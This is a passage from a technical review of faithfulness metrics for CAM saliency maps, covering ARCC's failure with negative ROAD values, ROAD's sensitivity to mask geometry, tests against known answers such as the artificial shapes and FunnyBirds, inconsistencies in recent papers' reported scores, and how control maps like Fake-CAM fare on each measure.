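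Brightening the map lowers ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. If coherency was close to 1 both times, complexity must have risen from about 0.17 to about 0.57. All three control maps have a low ARCC, as expected when one part of a harmonic mean is near zero.

Unlike ADCC, ARCC can fail because one of its inputs, ROAD, can be negative, and a harmonic mean needs positive numbers. ROAD is negative when removing the "least relevant" pixels does more damage than removing the "most relevant" ones. With a coherency of 1 and a complexity of 0.2, a ROAD of −0.2 gives an ARCC of −1.09, and a worse ROAD of −0.5 gives 12, although the maximum is supposed to be 1. The unrescaled coherency can also be negative. The paper gives no rule for negative values. Counting them as zero would be the obvious choice, and anyone who implements ARCC should check how the code handles them.

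#### What the debiasing leaves in place

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred finished saliency maps or replaced each value with the highest one nearby. Neither step uses the network, so neither can add information about it. Yet both lowered the mean accuracy in the ROAD test in most comparisons. Lower accuracy counts as an improvement when the test removes the most relevant pixels first. The paper infers that ROAD remains sensitive to the geometry of the mask.

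That seems right, though the improvement could still be real. A noisy map can contain the right information and still rank individual pixels badly, and averaging over neighbours may correct the ranking. The result matters most when comparing smooth maps, such as those from CAM methods, with grainy ones computed from pixel gradients, because part of any gap between them may come from smoothness alone.

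*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) reports ROAD alongside deletion and insertion for a dataset of satellite images of burned land, and describes ROAD as reducing some artefacts of removal without eliminating them. The nine methods in its ROAD table rank in the same order in both directions, from the paper's own method at the top to FullGrad at the bottom. Rong and colleagues set out to achieve this agreement between directions, which older fills often failed to produce.

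### Measures against a known answer

Control maps can show whether a measure gives nonsense maps poor scores, but checking whether it ranks sensible maps correctly requires data for which the correct explanation is known. On two such datasets, the artificial shapes and FunnyBirds, where AD correlated least with the ground truth, Domeniconi and colleagues also scored complexity, coherency, ADCC, ROAD and ARCC. ARCC had the highest correlation on the shapes. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were too close to separate.

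The two tests define the true score differently. For the shapes, it is the cosine similarity between the map and the outline. If a shape covers a share *a* of the image, and a map is 1 inside a region of size *b* that contains the shape and 0 elsewhere, the similarity is the square root of *a*/*b*. For a shape that covers 1 percent of the image, a region four times as large scores 0.5 and a map of all ones scores 0.1. Both maps keep the shape fully visible, so AD would be near zero for each, but complexity would be 0.04 for the first and 1 for the second. A measure that includes complexity therefore has an advantage when the correct region is always small.

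FunnyBirds is a more demanding test of a map. Its score averages three criteria: whether the map includes the parts that the network needs, whether the importance it gives each part matches the change in output when that part is removed, and whether it shifts to the right parts when the class being explained changes. ARCC has no lead over ROAD on this test. This suggests that its lead on the shapes came from their size, and that ARCC tracks faithfulness mostly through its ROAD component.

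The paper's test of its new method, RefineCAM, supports the same conclusion. RefineCAM multiplies the maps from several layers together, and the paper uses ARCC to compare multiplication with alternatives such as the geometric mean. For LayerCAM, multiplication scored 0.74 and the geometric mean 0.70. But the geometric mean is a root of the same product, so it ranks the pixels identically, and ROAD has to be the same apart from the random noise in its fill. The advantage of multiplication must come from coherency and complexity, most likely because the product is darker. That may make the heatmap tidier, but it isn't evidence that multiplication finds the right pixels. The paper's explanation, that multiplication filters noise better, needs other support.

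So the evidence for ARCC comes from the people who proposed it, and they use it to promote a method of their own. They also took all the CAM maps from the end of the shallowest stage of each network, while most published evaluations use the last convolutional layer. AI, AG, insertion and deletion were not part of the comparison. The case against AD is stronger than the case for any particular replacement, since AD came last on both datasets and its indifference to extra area follows directly from the formula. (The possible error in the denominator of the paper's AD remains a reason not to lean on the exact size of the gap.)

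### What papers report

Eshghi and colleagues call evaluation in this field "fragmented". Their table of metrics in use lists deletion, insertion, AD with the increase in confidence, ADCC and ROAD, but not AG. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 have few metrics in common.

| Paper | AD | AI | AG | Other tests of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAFAR* (2025) | yes | yes | yes | coherency, complexity, ADCC |
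| Khadka and colleagues (2026) | yes | yes | no | coherency, complexity, ADCC, Average Drop in Deletion |
| Dekdegue and colleagues (2026) | yes | yes | no | insertion, deletion and their difference |
| *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) | no | no | no | insertion, deletion, ROAD |
| *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) | no | no | no | insertion, deletion, localisation, weight randomisation |

The results in *JAFAR* show that using more measures can change which method looks best. Among ten ways of enlarging Grad-CAM's feature maps on a vision transformer, SAPA would be the choice on AD and AI alone, since it has the best score on both (8.5 and 32.7). But it also has the highest complexity (69.6 percent) and the second-worst ADCC (55.4). The paper's own method has a worse AD (17.4) but the best AG (6.5) and ADCC (73.3).

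These ADCC values are not comparable with those from Poppi and colleagues, because *JAFAR* defines complexity as the share of pixels above zero rather than the average pixel value. Four pixels with values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have a complexity of 47.5 percent by the average and 100 percent by the count. The count has the advantage of giving the half-brightness map an ADCC of almost 0, since nearly every pixel is above zero and the complexity is therefore almost 1. However, it also makes a faint halo around an object raise complexity as much as a halo at full brightness.

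Khadka and colleagues introduce DD-CAM, which searches for a small set of feature maps sufficient to preserve the network's prediction. It has the best ADCC on both groups of convolutional networks, but on transformers Score-CAM scores higher, 0.8103 to 0.7985. The table's other columns cast doubt on the transformer ranking. Score-CAM's average AD, coherency and complexity are 0.1529, 0.8641 and 0.2883, and combining them with ADCC's harmonic mean gives 0.8015. Computing ADCC for each image and then averaging cannot give a higher result, so 0.8103 is impossible unless the team used a different formula. The same calculation from averages gives DD-CAM 0.896, well above Score-CAM. The paper also describes coherency as agreement between confidences, not between maps, which may be loose wording or a real difference in the code.

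Dekdegue and colleagues report that Fusion-CAM, which blends a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map, has the best AD and AI on all six datasets. Part of this advantage comes from how the method was designed and tuned. It weights each map by how much the masked image raises the class score over a black image, and the team set its noise threshold at 10 percent after comparing AD and AI at several settings on the same datasets. Results are more mixed on insertion and deletion, which the method doesn't target. On ImageNet, Fusion-CAM has the best insertion score (67.12), but three of the six rivals have better deletion scores, and it leads Group-CAM by 47.86 to 47.62 on insertion minus deletion.

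None of the main results tables in these three CAM evaluations includes a control map.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* replaces AD and AI with other tests, including weight randomisation, which does not mask the image. This test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the classifier's final layers, and measures how much the map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. In the paper's experiments, randomising the classifier head barely changed Eigen-CAM's maps, because the method never uses the class.

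This check catches every fixed map, including Fake-CAM, the half-brightness map and a bright circle in the middle of each picture. It would pass a random map that the program redraws each time, because that map changes whether or not the weights do. It also doesn't test whether a map that responds to the weights marks the right pixels, so it can rule out a method but can't rank the ones that remain.

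### Control maps against measures

The table collects the ImageNet results of Poppi et al., Zhang et al., and Domeniconi et al. "Caught" means that the control scored clearly worse than real methods, and "passes" means that it scored as well or better. "Untested" means that none of the three teams reported that combination. Where no team measured coherency or complexity, the entry follows from the measure's definition.

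Some of the missing results are easy to guess. The half-brightness map, like Fake-CAM, leaves almost all its pixels tied, so its insertion and deletion scores should be nearly the same as Fake-CAM's. The scores for a fixed central circle are harder to predict, and that map should be tested first. It might do well on insertion, deletion and even ROAD, because subjects tend to be in the middle of the picture.

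| Measure | Fake-CAM | Half-brightness map | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | passes | passes | scored, no separate verdict |
| AI | passes on most networks | untested | untested |
| AG | caught on convolutional networks, ties with some methods on transformers | untested | untested |
| Deletion | caught | untested | untested |
| Insertion | caught, except on VGG-16 in one study | untested | untested |
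| Coherency | passes | passes | passes only if the program reuses the map |
| Complexity | caught | 0.5, close to some real methods | 0.5, close to some real methods |
| ADCC | caught | passes | scored, no separate verdict |
| ROAD | caught | caught | caught |
| ARCC | caught | caught | caught |
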